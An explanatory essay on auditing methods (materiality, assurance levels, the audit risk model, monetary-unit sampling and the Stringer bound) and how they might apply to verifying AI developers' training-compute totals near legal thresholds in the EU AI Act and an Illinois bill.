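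According to Ho, John White, a former SEC official, said at the 2024 meeting that he had asked many people whether the list of circumstances had gaps and had heard of none. Turner, the former chief accountant, blamed most of the problems on oversight and enforcement. Preeti Choudhary gave figures from about 2,500 audits. Managers waived every correction the auditor proposed in 41% of them and made every correction in 10%. In fewer than 1%, managers waived errors larger than materiality, but 12% of those companies later restated their accounts.

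### Small profits and small losses

Managers who know where a threshold is can aim for the favourable side of it. Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found that unusually few companies reported small losses and unusually many reported small profits. They took this as evidence that managers adjust earnings to avoid a loss.

Durtschi and Easton (2005), in *Earnings Management?*, argued that the researchers' methods could produce the same pattern. To compare large and small companies on one chart, researchers often divide each company's profit by its share price or market value. But investors tend to value loss-making companies differently from profitable ones. If a company with a small loss has a lower share price than one with an equally small profit, dividing by price leaves a gap just below zero by moving the loss further down.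 Some studies also required data that loss-making companies were less likely to have, which excluded more of them from the sample.

In *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, Burgstahler and Chuk (2015) replied that Durtschi and Easton had removed the gap by changing the method but had not shown that the original method created it. When profits are not scaled by company size and the chart's bars are of equal width, most of the companies near zero are the smallest ones. When Burgstahler and Chuk made the bars wider for larger companies, the gap reappeared for all but the smallest quarter of companies, where the result was inconclusive. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* reached a similar conclusion from earnings per share.

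This reply seems persuasive, though later evidence is mixed. Burgstahler and Chuk cite a study by Gilliam and colleagues, who found that the gap disappeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting. That would suggest the gap came from managers' behaviour, since the scaling methods had not changed. But Degiannakis and colleagues still found a gap in American data from 2000 to 2020.

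Even a genuine gap does not show which companies acted, or whether they did so through accounting choices or real business decisions, as Burgstahler and Chuk point out. A manager can raise this year's profit by lowering the estimate of how much customers will fail to pay, which changes only the accounts, or by cancelling an advertising campaign, which changes the business. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) looked for signs that accounting estimates were behind the small profits but could not confirm that they were.

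*Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) separates accounting adjustments from real changes to operations by their later effects. A company that understates its bad debts by $10 this year must record an extra $10 of cost later, with no matching movement of cash, whereas a company that cuts advertising loses cash sales. For companies with a small rise in annual profit but no growth in sales, the paper estimates that 35% of the adjustment to profit was real and 65% was accounting. Among companies that just met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts, it found only accounting adjustments, probably because a few weeks is too short to change how a business operates.

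These averages depend on a model of what profits would otherwise have been and cannot show what any one company did. Some accountants doubt this whole line of research. Gerakos and colleagues quote Ball (2013), who asks how academics can detect widespread manipulation that auditors, with much better information, apparently miss.

### Banks that stay small

Banks also cluster below size limits, and here the evidence more clearly suggests real adjustment. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced heavier supervision and lower card fees for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post by New York Fed economists, examined quarterly figures for banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion. The share of figures below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% afterwards. The economists found no such shift between $7 billion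 and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. The share of banks just under the line that went on to cross it fell from 15% to 7%.

The clustering also appears and disappears as the rules change. Banks clustered below a $250 million limit from 1996 to 2004 but had not done so before the rule existed, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Strategically Staying Small* (2022). In 2019, regulators replaced a $50 billion limit with new ones, including $100 billion and $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) found less clustering below $50 billion afterwards and more below those two new limits, especially $100 billion. Very few banks are that large, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the pattern to chance.

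Banks near $10 billion in assets slowed their growth, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, according to *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just under the Act's size thresholds also expanded lending more slowly. A bank that does this and reports $9.9 billion may have an accurate balance sheet. It has avoided the extra rules by staying small, which is legal and may be what legislators wanted.

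### French companies with 49 employees

In France, a similar cluster turned out to be mostly misreporting. French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and share profits with staff, among other duties. On tax returns, far more companies declare 49 employees than 50. Economists had taken this to mean that companies were refusing to grow, and one study put the cost of the rules at 3.4% of French GDP.

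In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and colleagues recounted each company's employees from payroll records, using the same definition as the tax return. The spike in the number of companies with 49 employees disappeared. Many companies that had declared fewer than 50 employees had 50 or more.

Only 10% to 20% of companies declared exactly the recounted number, so honest mistakes were common. Honest mistakes should not become more frequent at the legal limit, but the share of companies declaring too few employees jumped from about 50% to 70% once the true number reached 50. Companies with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, and companies with 51 to leave out two, both of which brought the declared figure to 49.

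Companies risked little by under-reporting their headcount. A wrong headcount on the tax return carried no tax penalty, while errors in the payroll records could lead to heavy fines. The duties that apply above a size threshold legally depend on a different count, based on full-time equivalents. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) describes this count as complex to calculate and difficult to verify. Unions and employees therefore tended to rely on the declared figure, which was often public. The share of companies with a works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% when the declared number passed 49.

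The clusters of French companies at 49 employees and American banks at $9.9 billion in assets look alike on a chart. Askenazy and colleagues could identify misreporting only because they had a second record that employers could not easily manipulate. A regulator with only a developer's own compute total cannot make that comparison.

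## Reasonable assurance: how sure the auditor has to be

Even if an outsider tested a developer's compute total, the test could miss errors. Materiality sets how large an error the auditor will tolerate. Accountants use a separate term, the level of assurance, for how confident the auditor must be that no larger error exists.

People easily confuse materiality with the risk of missing a material error, partly because 5% is a common figure for both. The manufacturer's auditor sets materiality at 5% of profit, or $2 million, and might also plan for a 5% risk of missing an error larger than that. The first 5% is an amount of money and the second is a probability, and the auditor can change either one alone. Accepting a 20% risk with the same $2 million materiality would mean less work, while halving materiality to $1 million at the same 5% risk would mean more. A claim that a compute figure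 is "accurate to within 1%" is therefore incomplete without a confidence level.

### The levels and their wording

An audit gives reasonable assurance, which the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC) defines in *International Standard on Auditing 200* as "a high, but not absolute, level of assurance". Absolute assurance would be certainty that the accounts contain no material misstatement. The American rules for listed companies, the *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (PCAOB), use almost the same words. Both require the auditor to gather enough evidence to reduce audit risk to a low level. Audit risk is the risk of giving an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially misstated. Neither standard puts a number on "high" or "low".

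A training-compute total is not a financial statement, so an accountant hired to check one would probably work under a different standard. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers assurance on other kinds of claim, such as a sustainability report or a statement that a company has complied with a law. It allows either reasonable assurance or a weaker level called limited assurance, and readers can tell from the wording of the conclusion which one was given.

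| Level | Risk of missing a material error | How the conclusion might read for a compute claim |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | None | The total contains no material error (auditors do not give this conclusion) |
| Reasonable | Low | In our opinion, the developer's total is fairly stated in all material respects |
| Limited | Higher, but low enough for the conclusion to be useful | Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the total is materially misstated |

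The value of a limited conclusion depends on how hard the accountant looked. For limited assurance, the accountant may test fewer items, rely more on asking staff, and compare quarterly figures instead of monthly ones. The IAASB requires enough work to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is clearly more than inconsequential, but allows any level from there to just short of reasonable assurance. It therefore requires the report to summarise the work and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

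The choice between the levels of assurance depends on the consequences a wrong conclusion would have for the people relying on it. According to the IAASB, those consequences can be so serious that only reasonable assurance is worth having. A regulator reading a figure of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP seems to be in that position, because the figure alone may determine whether the developer has to notify the Commission.

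Choosing limited assurance would not help if the counting rules were unclear, for example if two engineers could read a law's definition of training compute differently and get totals on opposite sides of the threshold. The accountant needs suitable criteria, meaning rules for measuring the subject, and criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance.

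An accountant may also give different levels of assurance on different parts of a claim. A developer could obtain reasonable assurance on its main training run and limited assurance on later fine-tuning. But the legal threshold applies to the combined compute, so the limited assurance on fine-tuning would also limit how sure a regulator could be of the total.

### Why auditors do not promise certainty

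IFAC gives several reasons why an auditor cannot reduce audit risk to zero. One is that some figures in the accounts, such as how much customers will fail to pay, are estimates with a range of acceptable values that more testing will not narrow. This should be less of a problem for a finished model's compute total, which describes past operations rather than future events, although developers often have to estimate it.

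The limits on evidence apply more directly to compute claims. Managers may fail to provide records, on purpose or by accident, so auditors can never be certain they have seen everything. Several people may work together to forge a document, and auditors are not trained to authenticate documents. IFAC lets them accept records as genuine unless they have reason to think otherwise. Auditors also lack the legal powers of an official investigator, such as the power to search premises.

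The last reason is time and cost. Readers want an opinion while the accounts are still useful, at a reasonable price, and checking every record on the assumption that it might be false would take too long. But if only one procedure can provide the necessary evidence, difficulty or expense doesn't justify skipping it.

IFAC also says these limits are especially serious for certain matters, including fraud by senior managers, breaches of laws and regulations, and incomplete reporting of a company's dealings with related parties, such as its owners or affiliates. All three could arise together if a developer's managers deliberately kept its reported total below a threshold and an affiliate had run some of the training. A compute claim near a threshold is therefore close to the worst case for ordinary audit methods.

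### The audit risk model

Auditors need some way to decide how much evidence is enough. Many of them think about it with a simple formula:

*Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk*

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement would arise if the company had no checks of its own. Control risk is the chance that the company's checks, such as a second person approving each invoice, would fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it. The auditor can only assess the first two, because they depend on the company, but can lower detection risk by doing more or better tests.

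Suppose the auditor wants an audit risk of 5%. Stock is hard to count at this company, so the auditor assumes the worst and sets inherent risk at 100%. The company's controls would catch about half of all material errors, which makes control risk 50%. Rearranging the formula gives:

*Detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%*

The auditor must therefore plan tests that would miss a material error no more than one time in ten. If the controls were useless, control risk would be 100%, and the tests could miss a material error no more than one time in twenty.

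The PCAOB's *AU Section 350 Audit Sampling*, a standard it has since replaced, splits detection risk further. Before checking individual records, an auditor may compare the totals with expected figures, for instance by estimating sales from the number of goods shipped. If that comparison would miss 30% of material errors, the detailed checks can be less demanding. The table shows the acceptable risk that the detailed checks miss a material error, for an audit risk of 5% and an inherent risk of 100%.

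| Control risk | No comparison of totals | Comparison misses 50% | Comparison misses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 30% | 17% | 33% | 56% |
| 10% | 50% | No detailed checks needed | No detailed checks needed |

The auditor later uses the percentage in the table to choose a sample size. The bottom row is a little alarming because it lets an auditor drop the detailed checks based on two judgements about other safeguards. The PCAOB was more cautious and said only that the checks "may not be necessary".

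In the formula, inherent risk is the chance of an error larger than the auditor will tolerate, so it rises as the tolerance shrinks. A model reported at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is over the EU threshold only if its developer undercounted by more than a factor of three. If the chance of that is 4%, the risk is already below a 5% target before the auditor tests anything. For a model reported at 9.9 × 10²⁴, an undercount of just over 1% is enough. If the chance of that is 80% and the developer's own checks would catch half of such errors, detection risk can be no higher than 12.5% to meet the same target. These probabilities are illustrative, but they show why the same level of assurance could require almost no testing for one model and a great deal for another.

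### Problems with the formula

Nobody can measure the inputs, so an auditor who puts control risk at 50% is making an informed guess. If the true figure is 80%, the same tests leave an audit risk of 8%, and nothing in the audit file would reveal the error.

The risks are also not independent, because the errors that get past a company's controls are often the hardest for an auditor to find. Imagine 1,000 companies, each with a material misstatement in its records. In 800 of them a clerk made a mistake, and in 200 a senior manager falsified the figures. The controls catch 500 of the mistakes but none of the frauds, since the managers can override them. Half of the misstatements survive, so control risk is 50%. The auditors' tests miss 5% of mistakes and 30% of frauds, which averages 10% across the original 1,000. Multiplying 50% by 10%, as the formula does, gives an audit risk of 5%, or 50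 companies. But the misstatements left for the auditors to find are 300 mistakes and 200 frauds. They miss 75 of these, 15 mistakes and 60 frauds, so the true audit risk is 7.5%.

The multiplication still works if detection risk means the chance of missing an error that has already got past the controls. In the example that chance is 15%, and 50% of 15% is 7.5%. The PCAOB defined the risk for detailed checks this way, though the same appendix called the risks "independent". An auditor who follows this definition has to judge how well the tests find well-hidden errors, which is harder than judging how well they find errors in general.

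In the first worked example, someone who relies on an audit that found nothing wrong faces a risk of about 9%, even though the auditor planned for 5%. Of every 100 sets of accounts, 50 contain a material misstatement before the audit. The tests find 45 of these and miss five. The auditor therefore finds nothing wrong in 55 cases (the 50 correct sets plus the five misses), and five of those 55, or about 9%, are wrong. The planned 5% is the same five misses as a share of all 100 sets, and it is easy to misread as the risk that remains when the tests find nothing.

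Standard-setters have responded by treating the formula as an aid to thinking. IFAC describes risk assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than something auditors can measure precisely. It lets them express risk in percentages or words, and makes the formula optional. The PCAOB warned that its version did not include every factor, and its current standard on audit risk names the same components without multiplying them. This seems right. The formula correctly shows that weaker controls call for stronger tests, but the 5% is a planning target, not a measured failure rate, so a regulator that adopted "95% confidence, as in auditing" for compute claims would be borrowing a convention.

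Audit risk also excludes the chance that an auditor calls correct accounts wrong, which IFAC considers ordinarily insignificant. The PCAOB explained that an auditor who wrongly suspects an error does more work and usually discovers that the accounts were right. But extra work may never clear a developer whose compute total is 1% below a threshold if the best available measurement is uncertain by more than 1%.

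### How often auditors get it wrong

Nobody can observe audit risk directly, because that would require a list of all the materially wrong accounts that auditors had approved. Researchers and regulators have to rely on indirect signs of failure.

PCAOB inspectors can judge from an audit file whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for the opinion. A serious deficiency means that the auditor didn't have enough evidence for the assurance the opinion gave, though the accounts may still have been correct. Because inspectors partly target audits where they expect problems, the share of inspected audits with deficiencies probably overstates the share among all audits.

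Restatements are better evidence that something was wrong, since the company itself has withdrawn the old figures. But they reveal only the errors that somebody later found and the company agreed to correct, which may be a small fraction of the total. In Choudhary's 2024 figures, only 12% of the companies that had waived errors larger than materiality later restated. Some of those errors may have been immaterial for other reasons, but a low restatement rate still can't establish that auditors rarely miss material errors.

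The share of known frauds that external auditors discovered first is even harder to interpret. A low share might mean that audits are poor at finding fraud, that employees usually notice first, or that most frauds are too small for auditors to look for. The share also leaves out frauds that nobody has discovered and any that audits may have deterred. It does not measure the chance that an auditor would detect a large fraud, which a regulator would want to know when a developer has a reason to undercount.

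### What AI law asks for

Levi and colleagues point out that, of the three American states with a frontier AI law, only Illinois requires an independent audit. The details are in the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the version the Senate passed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendments in the House, which approved the bill 110 to 0, so the final text is probably the same.

An accountant would recognize some of the audit clause. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The report must describe the method and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

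The clause does not specify a level of assurance. An accountant would probably take its reference to generally accepted auditing standards to mean reasonable assurance, since an audit of accounts provides that level. But the clause doesn't identify which standards apply, and it requires the auditor to have demonstrated competence, including experience with people who have expertise in the safety of frontier models, but not to be an accountant. An AI safety firm could reasonably conclude that it only had to describe its findings, without giving an opinion at any particular level of confidence.

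Another provision could limit the evidence, because it lets the developer protect its secrets by making the auditor work on its premises and restricting copying, note-taking and the removal of documents. Under the IAASB's standard, the accountant has to keep a file from which an experienced outsider could follow the work and the conclusions. Strict security rules could make such a file difficult to keep.

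Even if Illinois courts read reasonable assurance into the clause, it would not clearly extend to the compute figure. The audit covers only Section 10 of the bill, and the compute threshold is in Section 5. The audit could still reach the figure indirectly, because Section 10 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model. If a large developer has one model well above the threshold and another that it puts at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, an auditor checking for missing reports ought to ask whether the second model is really below the threshold. But the bill doesn't require the auditor to recount the operations, and it doesn't specify how large an error to tolerate or how sure to be.

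In Europe, Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the Commission request information and evaluate models. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request can lead to fines. These fines give the Commission a means of compulsion that a financial auditor lacks, so it could obtain records that a developer would not volunteer. But the articles do not appear to set an assurance level for a compute figure, which leaves open how strong the evidence must be. The 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines concerns the size of an error, and a provider could be barely confident or almost certain that its estimate falls within that margin.

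None of these laws seems to specify how sure anyone must be that a reported total is right. If no outsider tests the total, detection risk is 100%. With the inherent and control risks from the first worked example, the chance that a material error goes unnoticed would be 50%, ten times the auditor's target.

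## Audit sampling: from tolerable misstatement to sample size

Once an outsider tests a figure, detection risk depends on how many items they test and how well. Before about 1900, many auditors checked every transaction of the year. According to *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), companies then grew too large for this and auditors began to test samples. For decades they chose sample sizes by judgment. In 1955 the institute published the samples that several accountants thought necessary for the same case, and these showed no clear pattern. Statistics later let auditors calculate the sample size from the tolerable misstatement (the largest error they will accept in the records they sample) and the risk they will take of missing a larger error.

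### Sampling risk and non-sampling risk

Suppose the auditor tests 59 of the wholesaler's 1,000 invoices. Those 59 may contain a smaller share of errors than the rest, which would lead the auditor to underestimate the errors in the accounts. This is an example of sampling risk, the risk that testing a sample leads to a different conclusion than testing every item in the same way.

The conclusion can be wrong in either direction. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the current sampling standard for audits of companies listed in the United States, distinguishes incorrect acceptance, where the auditor accepts a materially misstated balance, from incorrect rejection, where the auditor decides that a sound balance is materially misstated. Auditors worry more about incorrect acceptance, since the extra work that follows an incorrect rejection usually corrects the mistake. Auditors can make the same two mistakes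 when they test controls, for example by checking whether a manager approved each payment. An unlucky sample can make weak controls look strong, and the auditor may then do too little testing elsewhere.

Non-sampling risk is the risk of a wrong conclusion for any reason unrelated to sampling. The auditor may choose a test that cannot find the error, such as writing to customers in the company's records to look for unrecorded sales, or may examine a wrong invoice and not notice the mistake. A larger sample solves neither problem, and the PCAOB warns that an auditor can test every transaction and still miss a material misstatement.

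The PCAOB nevertheless holds that good planning, supervision and quality control can make non-sampling risk negligible, and its formula for planning samples assumes that they have. This assumption seems fair for clerical mistakes in familiar kinds of records, but much weaker for forgeries. An amended version of the PCAOB's paragraph on non-sampling risk takes effect on 15 December 2026, the same day as QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms manage quality (PCAOB, 2026).

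### How many clean items are enough

The simplest sampling plan expects to find no errors at all. If a share *p* of the items is wrong, one random draw picks a correct item with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* draws miss every error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An auditor who accepts a 5% risk of this sets the expression equal to 0.05 and solves for *n*:

*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

Because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, the sample size is about 3/*p*.

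| Share of items that are wrong | Clean items needed for 95% confidence | 3/*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

If at least 5% of invoices were wrong, an auditor who checked 59 at random would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of finding no errors. A sample without errors is therefore evidence that the error rate is below 5%, but it doesn't show that every other invoice is correct.

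The PCAOB gives a similar example for a test of controls in which the auditor will tolerate a 5% failure rate. If 60 items show no failures, the auditor may conclude that the true rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. If two or more fail, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a rate above 5% is too high. Two failures in 60 is only 3.3%, but if the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would still show two or fewer failures about 42% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

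The formula has no term for the size of the population, so a much larger population does not need a much larger sample. The chance of drawing a wrong item depends on the share of items that are wrong, whether there are a thousand invoices or a million. The formula assumes that the auditor could draw the same item twice, but in practice the auditor sets each tested item aside. Removing a correct item slightly raises the share of wrong items among those left, so small populations need somewhat fewer tests.

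| Invoices in the population, 5% of them wrong | Clean items needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 59 |
| 1,000,000 | 59 |

According to ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, population size has a negligible effect on sample size except in small populations. The same text appears in *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 530, Audit Sampling* (2026), issued by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB).

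A larger balance needs a larger sample when the tolerance is a fixed amount of money. If a company's receivables double and the auditor still tolerates only $1.5 million of error, the tolerable share halves and the sample doubles. For the same reason, cutting the tolerance to a tenth takes ten times as many tests.

### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

The 3/*p* rule counts wrong invoices, so an error in a $5 invoice counts the same as an error in a $500,000 invoice. But the auditor needs to know how many dollars are wrong. Monetary-unit sampling therefore treats each dollar as an item with an equal chance of selection. A dollar can't be audited on its own, so the auditor checks the whole customer balance that contains it.

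The manufacturer's customers owe it $60 million. Its auditor sets tolerable misstatement at $1.5 million, equal to performance materiality, though ISA 530 also allows a lower figure. The tolerable share is $1.5 million ÷ $60 million, or 2.5%. The 3/*p* rule then gives 3 ÷ 0.025 = 120 selections, one for every $500,000 of receivables. Auditors call this $500,000 the sampling interval and usually calculate it directly, by dividing tolerable misstatement by 3.

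To choose the 120 dollars, the auditor picks a random starting point between $1 and $500,000, say the 180,000th dollar. The auditor then adds up the customer balances in order, selecting that dollar and every 500,000th dollar after it.

| Customer | Balance | Running total | Selected dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120,000 | $120,000 | – |
| B | $90,000 | $210,000 | 180,000th |
| C | $30,000 | $240,000 | – |
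| D | $520,000 | $760,000 | 680,000th |
| E | $400,000 | $1,160,000 | – |
| F | $80,000 | $1,240,000 | 1,180,000th |

Customer D was certain to be selected because its balance is larger than the interval. Customer E had an 80% chance but was not selected, while customer F was selected despite having only a 16% chance. The auditor therefore spends most effort on large balances without ignoring small ones. A very large balance can contain two selected dollars, so the auditor may check slightly fewer than 120 customers.

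The factor of 3.0 comes from the 5% risk of missing a material error. If other work has already reduced that risk, the auditor can accept a higher risk in the sample and use a smaller factor. With no errors expected, the factor is −ln(*risk*).

| Acceptable risk of incorrect acceptance | Factor | Selections from $60 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.00 | 120 |
| 10% | 2.31 | 93 |
| 33% | 1.10 | 44 |
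| 70% | 0.36 | 15 |

The 33% row matches the audit risk model's case where the company's controls catch half of all material errors and a comparison of totals catches 70% of the rest. An auditor who trusts those two estimates can check 44 selections instead of 120.

### One small error

The auditor checks the 120 selections and finds one mistake. The manufacturer recorded customer F's debt at $80,000, but F owes only $60,000. The $20,000 error is far below the $100,000 level that this auditor treats as clearly trivial, but it still changes the result.

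The selected dollar in F's balance represents an interval of $500,000. The error is 25% of F's recorded balance, a percentage auditors call the tainting, so the auditor assumes that 25% of the interval is also error. The projected error is 25% × $500,000 = $125,000, which is the auditor's best estimate of the overstatement in the full $60 million.

A best estimate can easily be too low, so the auditor also calculates an upper limit, which the true overstatement should exceed no more than 5% of the time:

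*Upper limit = 3.0 × $500,000 + 1.75 × 25% × $500,000 = $1,718,750*

The first term, $1.5 million, is the limit the auditor would have reported if the sample had contained no errors. Auditors call it basic precision. It allows for errors that 120 draws could miss by chance.

The 1.75 is the amount the factor rises when the auditor finds one error instead of none. With no errors, the factor is 3.00, because a sample expected to contain three errors has about a 5% chance of containing none. With one error, the factor is 4.75, because a sample expected to contain 4.75 errors has about a 5% chance of containing one or none. (In symbols, λ = 4.75 roughly solves e^−λ × (1 + λ) = 0.05, where λ is the expected number of errors.) The auditor multiplies the 1.75 by 25% because a quarter of F's balance was wrong.

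| Part of the upper limit | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Basic precision | 3.0 × $500,000 | $1,500,000 |
| Projected error | 25% × $500,000 | $125,000 |
| Extra allowance for the error found | 0.75 × $125,000 | $93,750 |
| Upper limit | | $1,718,750 |

The upper limit of about $1.72 million is above the tolerable $1.5 million, so the sample does not support the recorded receivables, even though the projected error is only a twelfth of the tolerable amount. The plan assumed a sample with no errors, so basic precision took up the whole $1.5 million and any error would push the limit above it. If the error had been 1% of F's recorded balance instead of 25%, the limit would still have been $1,508,750.

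Planning for some error would have avoided this. Under the AICPA's method, an auditor who expects $125,000 of error multiplies it by 1.6, subtracts the resulting $200,000 from the tolerable $1.5 million and divides the remainder by 3.0. This reduces the interval to about $433,000 and adds 19 selections to the sample, for a total of 139. With the same single error, the upper limit would be $1.49 million, just inside the tolerance.

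### What the auditor does next

As with any misstatement, the auditor first has to find out what caused F's error. If the billing system applied last year's price list to one region, ISA 530 lets the auditor test all the customers in that region separately.

Managers usually want the auditor to treat an inconvenient error as a one-off and leave it out of the projection. ISA 530 allows this only in "extremely rare" circumstances, when further work has shown with a high degree of certainty that the error is not representative of the population. Without that work, the auditor must count F's $20,000 error at its projected value of $125,000.

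The auditor can also enlarge the sample. The AICPA describes doubling it by halving the interval to $250,000 and keeping the same starting point, so that the original selections stay in the sample. If the 120 new selections contain no errors, the upper limit falls to 3.0 × $250,000 + 1.75 × 25% × $250,000, or about $0.86 million, and the balance passes easily.

But extending a failed sample and testing again slightly raises the risk of incorrect acceptance. Suppose exactly 2.5% of the dollars in receivables are fictitious. The first 120 draws would miss all of them 5% of the time. If an auditor always doubles a failed sample and applies the same test again, the overall chance of accepting these receivables rises to about 5.7%. Repeated extensions would raise it further.

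*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023) presents a method that avoids this problem. It calculates a range for the total misstatement that stays valid after every draw, so the auditor can stop at any point without weakening the guarantee. It also limits the range without statistics, because the total misstatement must be at least what the auditor has already found and at most that amount plus the full value of everything still untested.

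The auditor can also get more evidence from a different kind of test. If a comparison of totals would catch half of all material errors, the auditor can accept a 10% risk in the sample instead of 5%. The lower factors at that risk level reduce the upper limit to 2.31 × $500,000 + 1.58 × $125,000, or $1.35 million, which passes. This is legitimate only if the auditor does the extra test and finds nothing wrong, because otherwise the auditor is loosening the standard after seeing the result.

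Finally, the auditor can ask management to find and correct similar errors. Correcting F's balance alone would lower the upper limit by only $20,000. If management went through the ledger and removed $300,000 of overstatements, the limit would fall to about $1.42 million and the corrected balance would pass. Management cannot simply deduct the projected $125,000, because the projection is a rough estimate of the misstatement and may not be precise enough to record.

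### The Stringer bound

The upper limit in this example is called the Stringer bound. Older statistical methods estimated uncertainty from the variation in a sample's errors. When every item in a sample is correct, there is no variation, so these methods can give an upper limit of zero, as if the auditor had checked everything. According to the National Academies, Stringer worked with Frederick Stephan of Princeton University on a procedure that still gives a reasonable limit for an error-free sample. This procedure appears to be the original form of monetary-unit sampling.

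With several errors, the auditor ranks the taintings from largest to smallest, *t₁*, *t₂* and so on, and calculates:

*Upper limit = interval × (3.00 + 1.75t₁ + 1.55t₂ + 1.46t₃ + …)*

The multipliers shrink because each further error adds less to the uncertainty than the one before. The auditor checks every balance larger than the interval, so the formula leaves these balances out and their actual errors are added at the end. In an AICPA example with an interval of $5,000 and a basic precision of $15,000, six errors totaling only $1,426 led to a projected error of $13,000 and an upper limit of $35,253.

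The bound is cautious because basic precision treats every error the sample missed as a 100% error, as if the customer owed nothing. If the manufacturer's auditor knew that no error was more than 25% of the recorded balance, the upper limit would be 4.75 × 25% × $500,000, or about $0.59 million instead of $1.72 million. The auditor rarely knows this, and the cautious assumption protects against the worst case of a few large, invented customers.

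It also makes partial errors harder to miss than the 5% suggests. Fictitious balances totaling $1.5 million make up 2.5% of the manufacturer's receivables. If the $1.5 million came instead from 25% errors, it would be spread across $6 million of recorded balances, or 10% of the total, and 120 random draws would almost never miss them all.

This caution means that companies with sound accounts will often fail the test. If the manufacturer's true overstatement were $300,000, a fifth of the tolerable amount, and consisted entirely of 25% errors, those errors would lie in $1.2 million of balances, or 2% of the receivables. A sample of 120 random dollars would hit at least one of them about 91% of the time, and under a plan that expects no errors, one hit is enough to fail. The auditor would then have to do more work on an acceptable balance.

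The AICPA lists this tendency among the disadvantages of monetary-unit sampling. Where auditors expect many errors, the AICPA suggests considering classical variables sampling, which estimates the total from the average and spread of the tested items and may need a smaller sample. With classical variables sampling, auditors can accept misstated balances too often when the records contain very large items or errors and the sample is not large. Monetary-unit sampling also works best for finding overstatements, because an understated balance has fewer dollars to select and a missing one has none.

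### Samples chosen by judgement

Auditors may use either statistical or non-statistical sampling. ISA 530 counts a sample as statistical only if the auditor selects items at random and uses probability theory to evaluate the results. The most common non-statistical method is haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system but tries to avoid any pattern.

An auditor who uses non-statistical sampling still has to project errors from the sample to the population. In an example from the PCAOB, the auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds $3,000 of overstatements in the 50 items. Since the sample is a twentieth of the population, the projected error is $60,000. The auditor then judges whether the projected error is far enough below the tolerable misstatement. The PCAOB considers a projected error of $10,000 reassuring when the tolerable misstatement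 is $50,000, but gives no rule for how close the two amounts can be.

An auditor can choose a reasonable sample by judgement. The AICPA describes Jones, a fictional auditor who tests 110 customer balances with a tolerable error of $130,000 and projects an error of $37,300. Jones accepts the balance without calculating an upper limit. According to a footnote, a sample of 110 would imply a risk of about 10%, based on statistical tables. Jones could have defended that figure, but an auditor who doesn't calculate the risk can't know whether it is 10% or 40%.

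The PCAOB expects a properly designed non-statistical sample to be about as large as an efficient statistical one, or larger. This removes the main temptation to sample by judgement, which is to test fewer items. The selection can still be biased, because people who try to pick "at random" tend to avoid items that are hard to find or awkward to check.

### What audit firms do

Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed the sampling experts at the Big Four and two other international firms. Four of the six firms emphasised statistical methods for testing amounts, most commonly monetary-unit sampling. For tests of controls, the six split evenly between statistical and non-statistical methods. The firms' inputs for those tests implied samples of 22 to 59 items. Both ends of that range follow from the zero-error formula. If a sample contains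 no errors, 22 items give 90% confidence that fewer than 10% of the population is wrong, and 59 items give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% is.

The firms differed much more when testing amounts. The confidence they required from a sample ranged from 30% to 96%, depending on the risk and on what other tests had shown. Two firms often planned for no errors, while another planned for errors of 20% of the tolerable misstatement. For the manufacturer's receivables, the sample needs 120 selections for 95% confidence with no expected errors. Planning for errors at that 20% level raises the sample to 177, and dropping to 30% confidence with no expected errors lowers it to 15.

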